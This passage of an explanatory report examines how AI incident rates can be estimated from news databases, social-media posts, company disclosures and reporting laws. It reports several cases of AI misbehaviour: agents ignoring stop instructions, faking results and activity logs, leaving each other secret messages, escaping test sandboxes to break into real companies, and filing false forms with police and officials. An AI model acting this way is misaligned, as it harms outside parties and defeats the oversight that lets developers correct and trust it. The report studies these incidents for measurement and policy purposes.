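A harm that develops slowly may enter the data only through its worst outcome. In one case, a 14-year-old spent months in a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before dying by suicide, and the researchers coded the harm as loss of life. A teenager who became equally dependent on the chatbot and survived would probably not be in the data, so the entries can't show how often dependence leads to death.

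For harms too diffuse or private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. In such a survey, researchers can ask a random sample of teenagers about their sleep, friendships and chatbot use without requiring them to identify an incident. The researchers would still have to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, since lonely teenagers may use chatbots more.

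### An unknown population

Contact researchers have a list of the people they are studying, so in Marseille they knew that 52 of the 379 students were missing from the sensor data. Nobody has a comparable list of AI deployments. Mengesha and colleagues say that figures on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public for most kinds of harm.

This makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. A student who returns a nearly empty contact diary has probably met few people, though they may have left some out. If a database has no incidents from a country's hospitals, the hospitals may not use AI, may use it safely, or may have many incidents that no editor hears about. The method of filling in missing people can't help, because it requires knowing how many people are missing.

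Some users also hide their exposure to AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* suggests that people often conceal unauthorised use of AI at work or in their studies, so incidents may be common but rarely reported. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to prepare accounts has a reason to describe its mistake as their own. Neither the incident count nor the employer's record of exposure would then include the case.

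### Entries that are not single incidents

The identity *R* = *E* × λ × π̄ counts distinct incidents, but databases contain entries. If each detected incident produces *k* entries on average, then

expected entries = *E* × λ × π̄ × *k*

In the Marseille study, *k* was 1 because each pair of students counted as one link. AI incident databases have no equally simple rule.

AIM's four-day window can split one story into several entries. According to the OECD, the software then uses a language model to look for a match among the ten most similar existing entries. This second check still misses some duplicates. For 2024 and 2025 together, Mengesha and colleagues found 85 AIM entries about chatbots and self-harm in the US, but only four distinct individual cases.

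Duplicates are probably more common for severe incidents, since a death can lead to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement, each with its own coverage. In the earlier example, a database received 10 minor, 20 moderate and 40 severe reports. If every severe incident produced three entries, severe incidents would make up 80 per cent of entries instead of 57 per cent. An analyst who then corrected for detection would estimate 300 severe incidents when there were 100.

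Many of the 85 entries were composites rather than duplicates. Composites are articles about a general pattern, such as chatbots responding badly to people in distress, and they describe either no particular incident or an unknown number of them.

Grouping several incidents into one entry makes the count too low. The AIID has a single entry for an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that such reports often lack the details an editor would need to separate the crashes. If some of the crashes also have their own entries, the database counts those twice and still misses the others.

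The AIID's editors have proposed recording repeated cases as "variants", which have the same cause, type of harm and AI system as a known incident. This would help when a translation tool makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, but someone would still have to find those cases.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. That is a safe assumption for bad chatbot responses, which must far outnumber AIM's entries, but less safe for deaths and injuries that the press covers thoroughly. For example, AIM has 77 self-harm matches for 2025, while its individual cases involve four people. Counting each match as one victim would give nearly twenty times that number.

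### False and disputed entries

The contact model removes real links and never adds false ones. The Marseille diaries contained links that the sensors had not recorded, but the researchers could compare the two records. A newspaper's account of an AI incident is often the only one available, and the OECD doesn't verify the articles that AIM uses.

Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was involved. One AIID entry concerns *Sports Illustrated* articles that critics said were written by AI and published under invented names. The magazine's publisher replied that the supplier of the articles had given assurances that humans wrote them. An outsider can't tell who is right by reading the articles.

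In another case, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly used AI to make fake nude images of their classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that the case led to a police investigation and proposals for new laws, although the police had recovered no images. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private group chats, so an analyst who accepted only confirmed incidents would leave out a case that probably happened.

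People who agree on what happened may still disagree about the cause. Paeth and colleagues accept that the AIID's but-for test may be impossible to answer. A person in a mental health crisis might have come to harm without a chatbot's encouragement, and the uncertainty would remain even if the company released every message.

False entries distort a count more once an analyst corrects for under-reporting. A false link in a diary adds one contact to the count. But in the earlier example with three levels of severity, a false report of a minor incident would add 1,000 incidents to the corrected total, while a false report of a severe one would add only 2.5. Courts and rival newspapers are also least likely to check reports of minor incidents.

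One remedy is to give each report *i* a probability *v*ᵢ of being genuine and estimate the total as the sum of *v*ᵢ/π(*s*ᵢ). Some AIID annotators take a step in this direction by marking each technical detail as known or potential, a scheme that covered 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024. But these labels are not probabilities, and somebody would have to investigate a sample of entries to find out how often each kind is right.

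### Incidents collected from social media

User posts can reveal incidents that no newspaper would print. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for evidence of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

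| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| After a cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 |
| After a stronger model scored the evidence and kept posts with at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| After merging posts about the same incident | 698 |

In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent failed to start the model its user had asked for, then pretended to be that model for seven hours. The AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers had collected, which supports the view that news-based databases miss many incidents.

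However, the researchers searched for words of shock and surprise, which selects for novelty even more directly than a newspaper does, so the 698 are not a random sample of what the databases miss. The search would miss somebody who calmly described losing a file and didn't include a screenshot.

X's users are also disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the data probably overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent chatbots in health care and education. Many professionals can't post transcripts because their work is confidential, and less technical users may not realise anything odd has happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but that nobody outside the AI companies can tell by how much. They have no count of the interactions in which an AI system could have schemed but didn't.

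The total also depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum score of 6 would have left 182. The score mainly measures how strong the evidence is and how strategic the behaviour seems, so it can't be used to measure severity. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that wrote a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. An AI tool that wiped a user's whole drive, including years of photographs, did more obvious damage but may have misunderstood a request to clear a cache.

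Both cases count as AI incidents, whatever caused them, but to count scheming, somebody has to decide whether the system was pursuing another goal or just made a mistake. The researchers told their model to assume a mistake when in doubt. Some cases rely on the AI's own explanation, as when a coding agent said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

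Two people rated 52 posts to check the model's scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect a low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 365 of the 895 posts with those scores would be false alarms.

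Merging posts can make the incident count too high or too low. The software could combine reports about the same product and type of action if they appeared within 60 days of each other and used similar enough wording. This would catch far more late reports than AIM's four-day window, but it might also combine reports from two people whose coding assistants deleted their files in the same month.

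Using X as the second list in an overlap estimate could make the estimated total too high, even though X doesn't depend on the news. X users tend to post about technical failures that newspapers ignore, while newspapers tend to cover deaths and lawsuits, so the two lists could share too few incidents.

### Modelling detection with more than severity

A defender of the contact model could reply that nothing in its mathematics limits detection to severity. An analyst can let the detection probability depend on several features at once, for example

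log(π / (1 − π)) = *a* + *b*₁ × severity + *b*₂ × novelty + *b*₃ × famous company + *b*₄ × English-language coverage

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection, which keeps π between 0 and 1. Each *b* measures how much a feature changes those odds when the other features stay the same.

This can correct serious errors. Suppose one kind of severe incident happens 200 times a year. In the first year, 20 of the cases are new in some way, and in the second year none are.

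| | First year, novel | First year, routine | Second year, routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Detection probability | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 16 | 9 | 10 |

Reports fall from 25 to 10 although the number of incidents hasn't changed. An analyst who used only severity would apply the first year's average detection probability of 12.5 per cent to the second year and estimate 80 incidents. One who also used novelty would divide the ten reports by 5 per cent and get the right answer, 200.

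To estimate the *b*s, researchers need a fuller count that includes these features for both reported and unreported incidents. Official reports of driverless-car crashes name the company and the city, so researchers could check whether a Waymo crash is more likely to enter the AIID than an equally severe crash involving a less famous company's car. They would have to measure novelty separately from press coverage, perhaps by counting similar crashes in the official reports over the previous year.

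The formula also assumes that a famous name multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor for a death as for a scratched bumper. Without that assumption, five levels of severity and three yes-or-no features would give 40 combinations, and each would need enough incidents to estimate its detection probability. Any list of features will also miss some influences, such as whether the victim knows a journalist or whether an editor has time for the story.

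Reporting also depends on novelty, so each report changes the chance that the next incident will be reported. A detection curve fitted to one year's news can therefore be wrong the next year, even if it includes every relevant feature.

Adding features to the model also can't supply a missing list of deployments, identify false entries, or determine whether a scam with 8,000 victims counts as one incident. There would still be no individual reports for the model to weight from the 1,000 women who missed an interview because of the hiring tool.

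## Where does it fail for incidents that AI companies disclose?

An AI company may have a full log of an incident and still decide not to disclose it, whereas a student who leaves a two-minute chat out of a contact diary has usually just forgotten it. The company's decision depends on how much disclosure would harm the company, and that harm is usually greater for severe incidents. The probability of detection could therefore fall as severity rises for incidents that only the company knows about.

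### The cost of disclosing and the chance of exposure

Suppose a company discovers that its AI model has harmed somebody, and nobody outside the company knows yet. Disclosing the incident would cost the company *D* in lost customers, legal claims and investigations. If it keeps quiet, outsiders will find out anyway with probability *q*. It would then pay a larger cost, *H*, because it would have to answer for the concealment as well as the harm. A company that cared only about money would disclose if

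*D* < *q* × *H*

If *H* is three times *D*, the company should disclose whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Severity doesn't appear in this rule. An incident ten times as severe might raise both costs tenfold, which would leave the decision unchanged unless exposure also became more likely.

Disclosure can also benefit a company, because customers and regulators may trust it more if it admits its mistakes. If this added trust is worth *B*, the condition becomes *D* − *B* < *q* × *H*. The table uses made-up amounts in millions of dollars.

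| Severity | Cost of disclosing (*D*) | Gain from candour (*B*) | Chance of exposure (*q*) | Cost if exposed (*H*) | Net cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.2 | 10% | 15 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Severe | 100 | 0.2 | 60% | 300 | 99.8 | 180 |

This company would disclose the minor incident, because doing so costs little and makes the company look honest. It would also disclose the severe incident, because outsiders would probably discover it anyway. It would hide the moderate one, so disclosure is lowest at moderate severity. If the severe incident had only a 20 per cent chance of exposure, hiding it would cost $60 million on average, and the company would hide that incident too.

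Few companies are this calculating about disclosure. Managers may want to warn the victims, and employees may threaten to go to the press. A legal duty to report also makes hiding an incident riskier. But none of these pressures necessarily grows with an incident's severity the way memory of a contact improves with its length.

### Correcting with the wrong curve

Suppose the 10,000 minor, 1,000 moderate and 100 severe incidents in the earlier example become public only if the companies involved disclose them. An analyst assumes that 10 per cent of minor incidents, 30 per cent of moderate ones and 80 per cent of severe ones become public. The table shows the corrected estimates if disclosure actually falls as severity rises, and if it is lowest for moderate incidents.

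| Severity | True number | Assumed detection | If detection falls: actual, then estimated number | If detection dips: actual, then estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 10% | 10%, then 10,000 | 10%, then 10,000 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 30% | 5%, then 167 | 1%, then 33 |
| Severe | 100 | 80% | 1%, then 1.25 | 80%, then 100 |
| All | 11,100 | | about 10,170 | about 10,130 |

If detection falls with severity, the estimated total is only 8 per cent too low, but the estimate for severe incidents is too low by a factor of 80. Checking the assumed detection curve against a full log of minor incidents would not reveal this error, because the curve is exactly right for those incidents. If detection is lowest for moderate incidents, the curve could pass checks against both minor and severe incidents while the estimate for moderate ones was still wrong by a factor of 30.

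A falling curve also reverses the earlier prediction about average severity. If minor, moderate and severe incidents lead to one, ten and 100 days lost, the average is 2.7 days for all incidents but only 1.5 for disclosed ones. Only one severe disclosure is expected each year, so more than a third of years would have none. In those years, the analyst would use the 95 per cent limit for a count of zero and conclude that there had probably been fewer than five severe incidents, when there had been 100.

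### Media attention and corporate losses

Economists have studied companies' incentives to hide other kinds of damage. Berlinger, Keresztúri and Lublóy, in *Self-regulation, media pressure, and corporate catastrophes*, model a company whose operations drift around a safe level. If they drift too far, the company suffers a loss, and the size of the loss is the distance past the safety limit. The company wants to hide it and journalists want to reveal it. The probability that a loss of size *S* becomes public is

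1 − e^(−*S* × PRESS)

where PRESS measures media attention on a scale from just above 0 to 1. A loss of size 1 has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public if PRESS is 0.1, and a 59 per cent chance if it is 0.9. For a loss of size 3, the chances are 26 and 93 per cent.

This curve rises with severity because Berlinger and colleagues assume, plausibly, that a bigger scandal attracts more journalists and whistleblowers. They also suggest that large, profitable companies can afford lawyers and security experts to deter journalists, so the curve may be much lower for some companies than for others.

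In the model, banks and shareholders step in as soon as a loss becomes public and return the company to its safe level. A company that hides its loss recovers more slowly and may suffer further losses in the meantime. In simulations, greater media attention therefore increased the number and size of public losses but reduced the number and size of losses overall.

The researchers then examined 4,547 losses that became public between 2011 and 2022 at 1,218 large companies. They describe the results as consistent with the model. But a database of public losses can't directly show that hidden ones became rarer, so the evidence for a fall in total losses comes mainly from the simulations.

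If the model is right, a change in detection can also change the true incident rate, which creates a problem for the identity *R* = *E* × λ × π̄. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in a year and 10 per cent become public. The next year, greater press attention raises detection to 20 per cent and makes companies more careful, so only 700 incidents occur. Reports rise from 100 to 140 while incidents fall by 30 per cent. Contact researchers rarely have this problem, because a better diary is unlikely to change how many people a student meets.

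There is some evidence for this effect outside the simulations. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study in which injuries at US mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings.

Companies can also admit a loss but understate its size. Berlinger and colleagues found evidence that this may be easier than hiding the loss altogether, especially for financial companies. In the table of AI incidents above, a severe incident that a company reported as minor would count as ten minor incidents after correction, instead of 1.25 severe ones.

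### What US companies have to tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose their material risks, including those from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the company's shares. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe these risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports, and they update that section in their quarterly reports. A company may be liable for false statements or misleading half-truths about material matters.

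This rule requires companies to disclose risks, not incidents. A company can comply by warning that its AI products might produce harmful content, without mentioning that one of them already has. It has to disclose a risk of harm to people outside the company only if that harm might cost investors money, through a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales.

*Whose Risks Count?* tested whether such filings nevertheless cover the harm that AI causes. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort the disclosed risks and the incidents into 24 types of risk. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

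| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of that type of harm in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after.

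The filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or public information. The researchers explain that failures hurt the company directly, while harm to society is spread so widely that no single victim can hold the company to account. A detection curve for these filings would therefore need to measure severity for investors, which may be only weakly related to severity for the people harmed.

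Even the 44.5 per cent figure is generous, because general warnings count as matches. In nearly half of the matches that the researchers checked and found valid, the passage was a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves, and only 1 per cent of incidents led to a revision that mentioned the incident. The researchers also cite Chincholikar and Chawla's earlier study of filings made after AI incidents, which found that companies rarely mention specific incidents.

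General warnings about AI have become common. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Something similar happened with cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, and their warnings became a worse guide to later breaches. Companies may also benefit from a warning, since one study found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand.

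The study included only incidents that were already in a public database, so it doesn't measure how many incidents companies conceal. It does show that a rule written for investors produces very few incident reports, even when backed by legal liability.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, discovered that an intruder had broken into its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They concluded that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried it out, but they didn't know which model the agents used.

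On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had breached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment.

By then the victim had published its account and reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI risked exposure, and the risk was high, if it kept quiet. Its announcement therefore can't show whether it would have disclosed the attack if no outsider had known about it.

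OpenAI later disclosed events that Hugging Face's notice had not covered. About a week after the first announcement, OpenAI said its models had also targeted three other companies, according to TechCentral.ie. In early August it said its agents had exploited a flaw in the infrastructure for its own cybersecurity tests weeks before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

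### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

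In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

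In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

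Anthropic's behaviour is hard to explain as a simple calculation of the damage from exposure. Two of the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept the break-ins secret, but it published an account a week after starting its search. It may have valued candour or felt that it owed the victims a warning. It may also have judged exposure more likely once it had told the victims. OpenAI's announcement had probably made disclosure less damaging, because Anthropic could present its incidents as milder than a rival's.

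Anthropic's July account described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and said that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the model believed. Although Anthropic corrected itself, the case shows a further difficulty with company disclosures, which is that the first public assessment of an incident's severity usually comes from the organisation responsible for it.

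After Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it also faced questions that a company that had found similar incidents and said nothing would not have received. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office also pointed out that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run, and asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable work until METR had finished its review.

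### Visa forms and a false police tip

The next disclosures concerned milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around data restrictions, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the cases it had found much less severe than the break-ins and said they had "minimal real-world impact".

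Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that one model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case. Stan also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that officials had processed none of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), one application dated from May and the other 19 from August.

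The officials who received these forms would have had trouble recognising them as AI incidents. An incomplete visa application from a language model probably looks much like one from a person who stopped halfway, and the police tip came without a name or contact details. The evidence that an AI had sent the forms was in Anthropic's records.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police made their own case public. Leaving out details can protect victims as well as the company, but it makes it harder for an editor to tell whether two reports describe the same incident.

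### Detection depends on searching

Anthropic published the break-ins before the visa forms, so severity did affect the order of disclosure. But severity didn't lead to the discovery of the break-ins. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, until someone looked at the transcripts that recorded it. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor had flagged misbehaviour that the company's employees never reported.

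A better model for incidents inside a company would separate the ways in which one can become public:

π = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *h* × *d*

Here *w* is the chance that an outsider reveals the incident, *h* is the chance that the company finds it if no outsider does, and *d* is the chance that the company then discloses it. Suppose *w* is 5 per cent and *d* is 80 per cent. If the company never searches its records and has only a 2 per cent chance of finding the incident by accident, the probability of detection, π, is 6.5 per cent. If it searches and has a 90 per cent chance of finding the incident, π is 73 per cent, about eleven times as high for an incident of the same severity.

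The formula also implies that a company that expects to disclose whatever it finds has an incentive not to look. By not looking, it avoids the consequences of disclosure and can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. So if a developer published nothing after July 2026, it may have searched and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or never searched. Counting it as a company with no incidents would reward developers that withhold what they find or never search.

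Companies that do search should publish how many records they examined, but a rate calculated from that number can mislead. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. After the wider search, the four incidents involved seven runs out of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold because the wider search covered a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never possible, not because Claude had become safer. Those transcripts should be excluded from the exposure.

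Tests by an outside organisation, the UK AI Security Institute, gave a very different figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns these tests, whose results the institute made public on 4 August. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. This rate can't be compared directly with either of Anthropic's, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and its count wasn't limited to break-ins. But it shows how much a rate depends on whether the model has an opportunity to cause harm.

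A thorough search of company records would still be the closest equivalent to the sensors in the Marseille school. But METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps, so even a thorough search of its records could miss incidents.

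## Would compulsory reporting of serious incidents give a true rate?

A legal duty to report means a company can't lawfully choose whether to disclose. If every company found and reported all its serious incidents, a regulator could count them exactly and divide by the amount of use to get their true rate. The count would still leave out milder incidents, which the law doesn't cover. The American state laws also set such a high threshold for reporting that none of the break-ins AI agents carried out in 2026 has clearly met it.

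### A detection curve with a step

A **reporting threshold** is the severity above which a rule requires a report. Ideally, the detection curve is a single step, with a detection probability of 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it. In the earlier example of 10,000 minor, 1,000 moderate and 100 severe incidents, a threshold just below "severe" would produce 100 reports. There would be no need to estimate detection probabilities, and comparisons between companies or years would be fair if everyone applied the same threshold. But the regulator would learn nothing about the other 11,000 incidents, which caused two-thirds of the harm.

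In practice, companies have to judge how severe each incident is, and their mistakes mean that some moderate incidents are reported and some severe ones are not. Suppose there are 100 severe incidents and 1,000 moderate ones. If companies wrongly class one in 20 of the moderate incidents as severe and one in five of the severe incidents as moderate, they will file 130 reports, 50 of them about moderate incidents. If they lean towards not reporting, they might report only one in 100 of the moderate incidents and half of the severe ones, which makes 60 reports.

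A duty to report also can't make a company find its incidents. In the previous section's model, an incident at a company that never searched its records had a 6.5 per cent chance of becoming public, assuming the company disclosed 80 per cent of what it found. If the law made it disclose everything it found, that chance would rise only to 6.9 per cent. For a company that searches thoroughly, the chance would rise from 73 to just over 90 per cent.

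### Estimating the incidents below the threshold

To estimate milder incidents from severe ones, an analyst has to assume how the two are related. California's law, for example, concerns catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, then for every incident above $1 billion there are 1,000^α incidents above $1 million. That is about 32 if α is 0.5, 1,000 if it is 1, and 31,600 if it is 1.5.

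The analyst could estimate α from the sizes of the losses above the threshold, but would need many such losses for a precise estimate. Even with 100 losses above $1 billion and an estimated α of 1, the 95 per cent range for α would be about 0.8 to 1.2, which implies roughly 250 to 4,000 incidents above $1 million for each one above $1 billion. The calculation also assumes that the Pareto distribution holds for smaller losses, which reports from above the threshold can't confirm.

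### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two sets of reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 already applies. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter deadline but essentially the same definition (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

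The federal government demanded reporting on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement from the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The statement calls reporting "not optional" but doesn't define an incident or set a penalty.

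| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious property damage | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 73 (as adopted in 2024) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same definition | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
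| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
| US task force, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | The task force told Anthropic to inform the public; no general rule |

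It is doubtful that the federal demand is a legal duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, though it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. Michael has since threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-ins.

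The day after the meeting, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards, even if no outsider is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving. The agencies leave a method for scoring severity to future work, so companies that follow the guidance have no common scale for setting a threshold.

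California's reports will not be enough to calculate a rate. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover how much the model was used, so that figure would have to come from somewhere else. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the yearly totals are anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to compare companies or check which incidents also appear in a public database.

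### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency office said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

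Legal researchers had anticipated this. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed the law's four categories of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

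Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to show, because the damage was far from catastrophic.

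The case for deception grew stronger about two weeks after the hearing, when METR published its finding that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A threshold that depends on what a model was doing and what its behaviour implies has a basic problem, because that information may emerge only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it before filing one.

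OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the EU's definition covers the breach either, because the Commission's guidance, which says cybersecurity breaches count, isn't binding. The same event could therefore appear in a European count but not in California's.

California's first yearly totals could well be zero. If they are, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no critical incidents, companies interpreted the definition narrowly, or companies ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but only if the violation is discovered.

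### When the threshold moves

In 2021, the US began requiring companies to report almost every driverless-car crash. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies no longer have to report crashes that only damage property if the damage is below $1,000.

The made-up figures below show how this affects a time series. The fleet has seven crashes per million miles throughout the year, of which 2.5 cause less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries. For simplicity, the threshold changes halfway through.

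| | First half | Second half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 20 million | 30 million | up 50% |
| All crashes | 140 | 210 | up 50% |
| Crashes reported under the rule in force | 140 | 135 | down 4% |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 7.0 | 4.5 | down 36% |
| Crashes above the new threshold | 90 | 135 | up 50% |

The reports seem to show a much safer fleet, although its safety has not changed. Applying the new threshold to both halves, as in the last row, avoids the error. An analyst can do this with real data only if the older reports describe the damage well enough to tell which crashes would still qualify. Otherwise, it is safer to compare only crashes that companies had to report under both versions, such as those with injuries.

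A dollar threshold also changes in effect even if nobody amends it. If repairs become more expensive, a dent that used to cost $900 to fix may cost $1,050 a few years later, so the same crash becomes reportable.

AI reporting laws will probably change often. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to adjust what companies report as they learn which events matter. That makes sense for spotting new dangers, but incident rates from before and after each change would not be directly comparable. Regulators could reduce this problem by collecting reports under both the old and new definitions for a year.

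### Auditing random samples of logs

The most direct way to count incidents below the reporting threshold is to check a random sample of records for harm. An auditor who does this knows each record's chance of being in the sample, unlike an analyst of voluntary reports.

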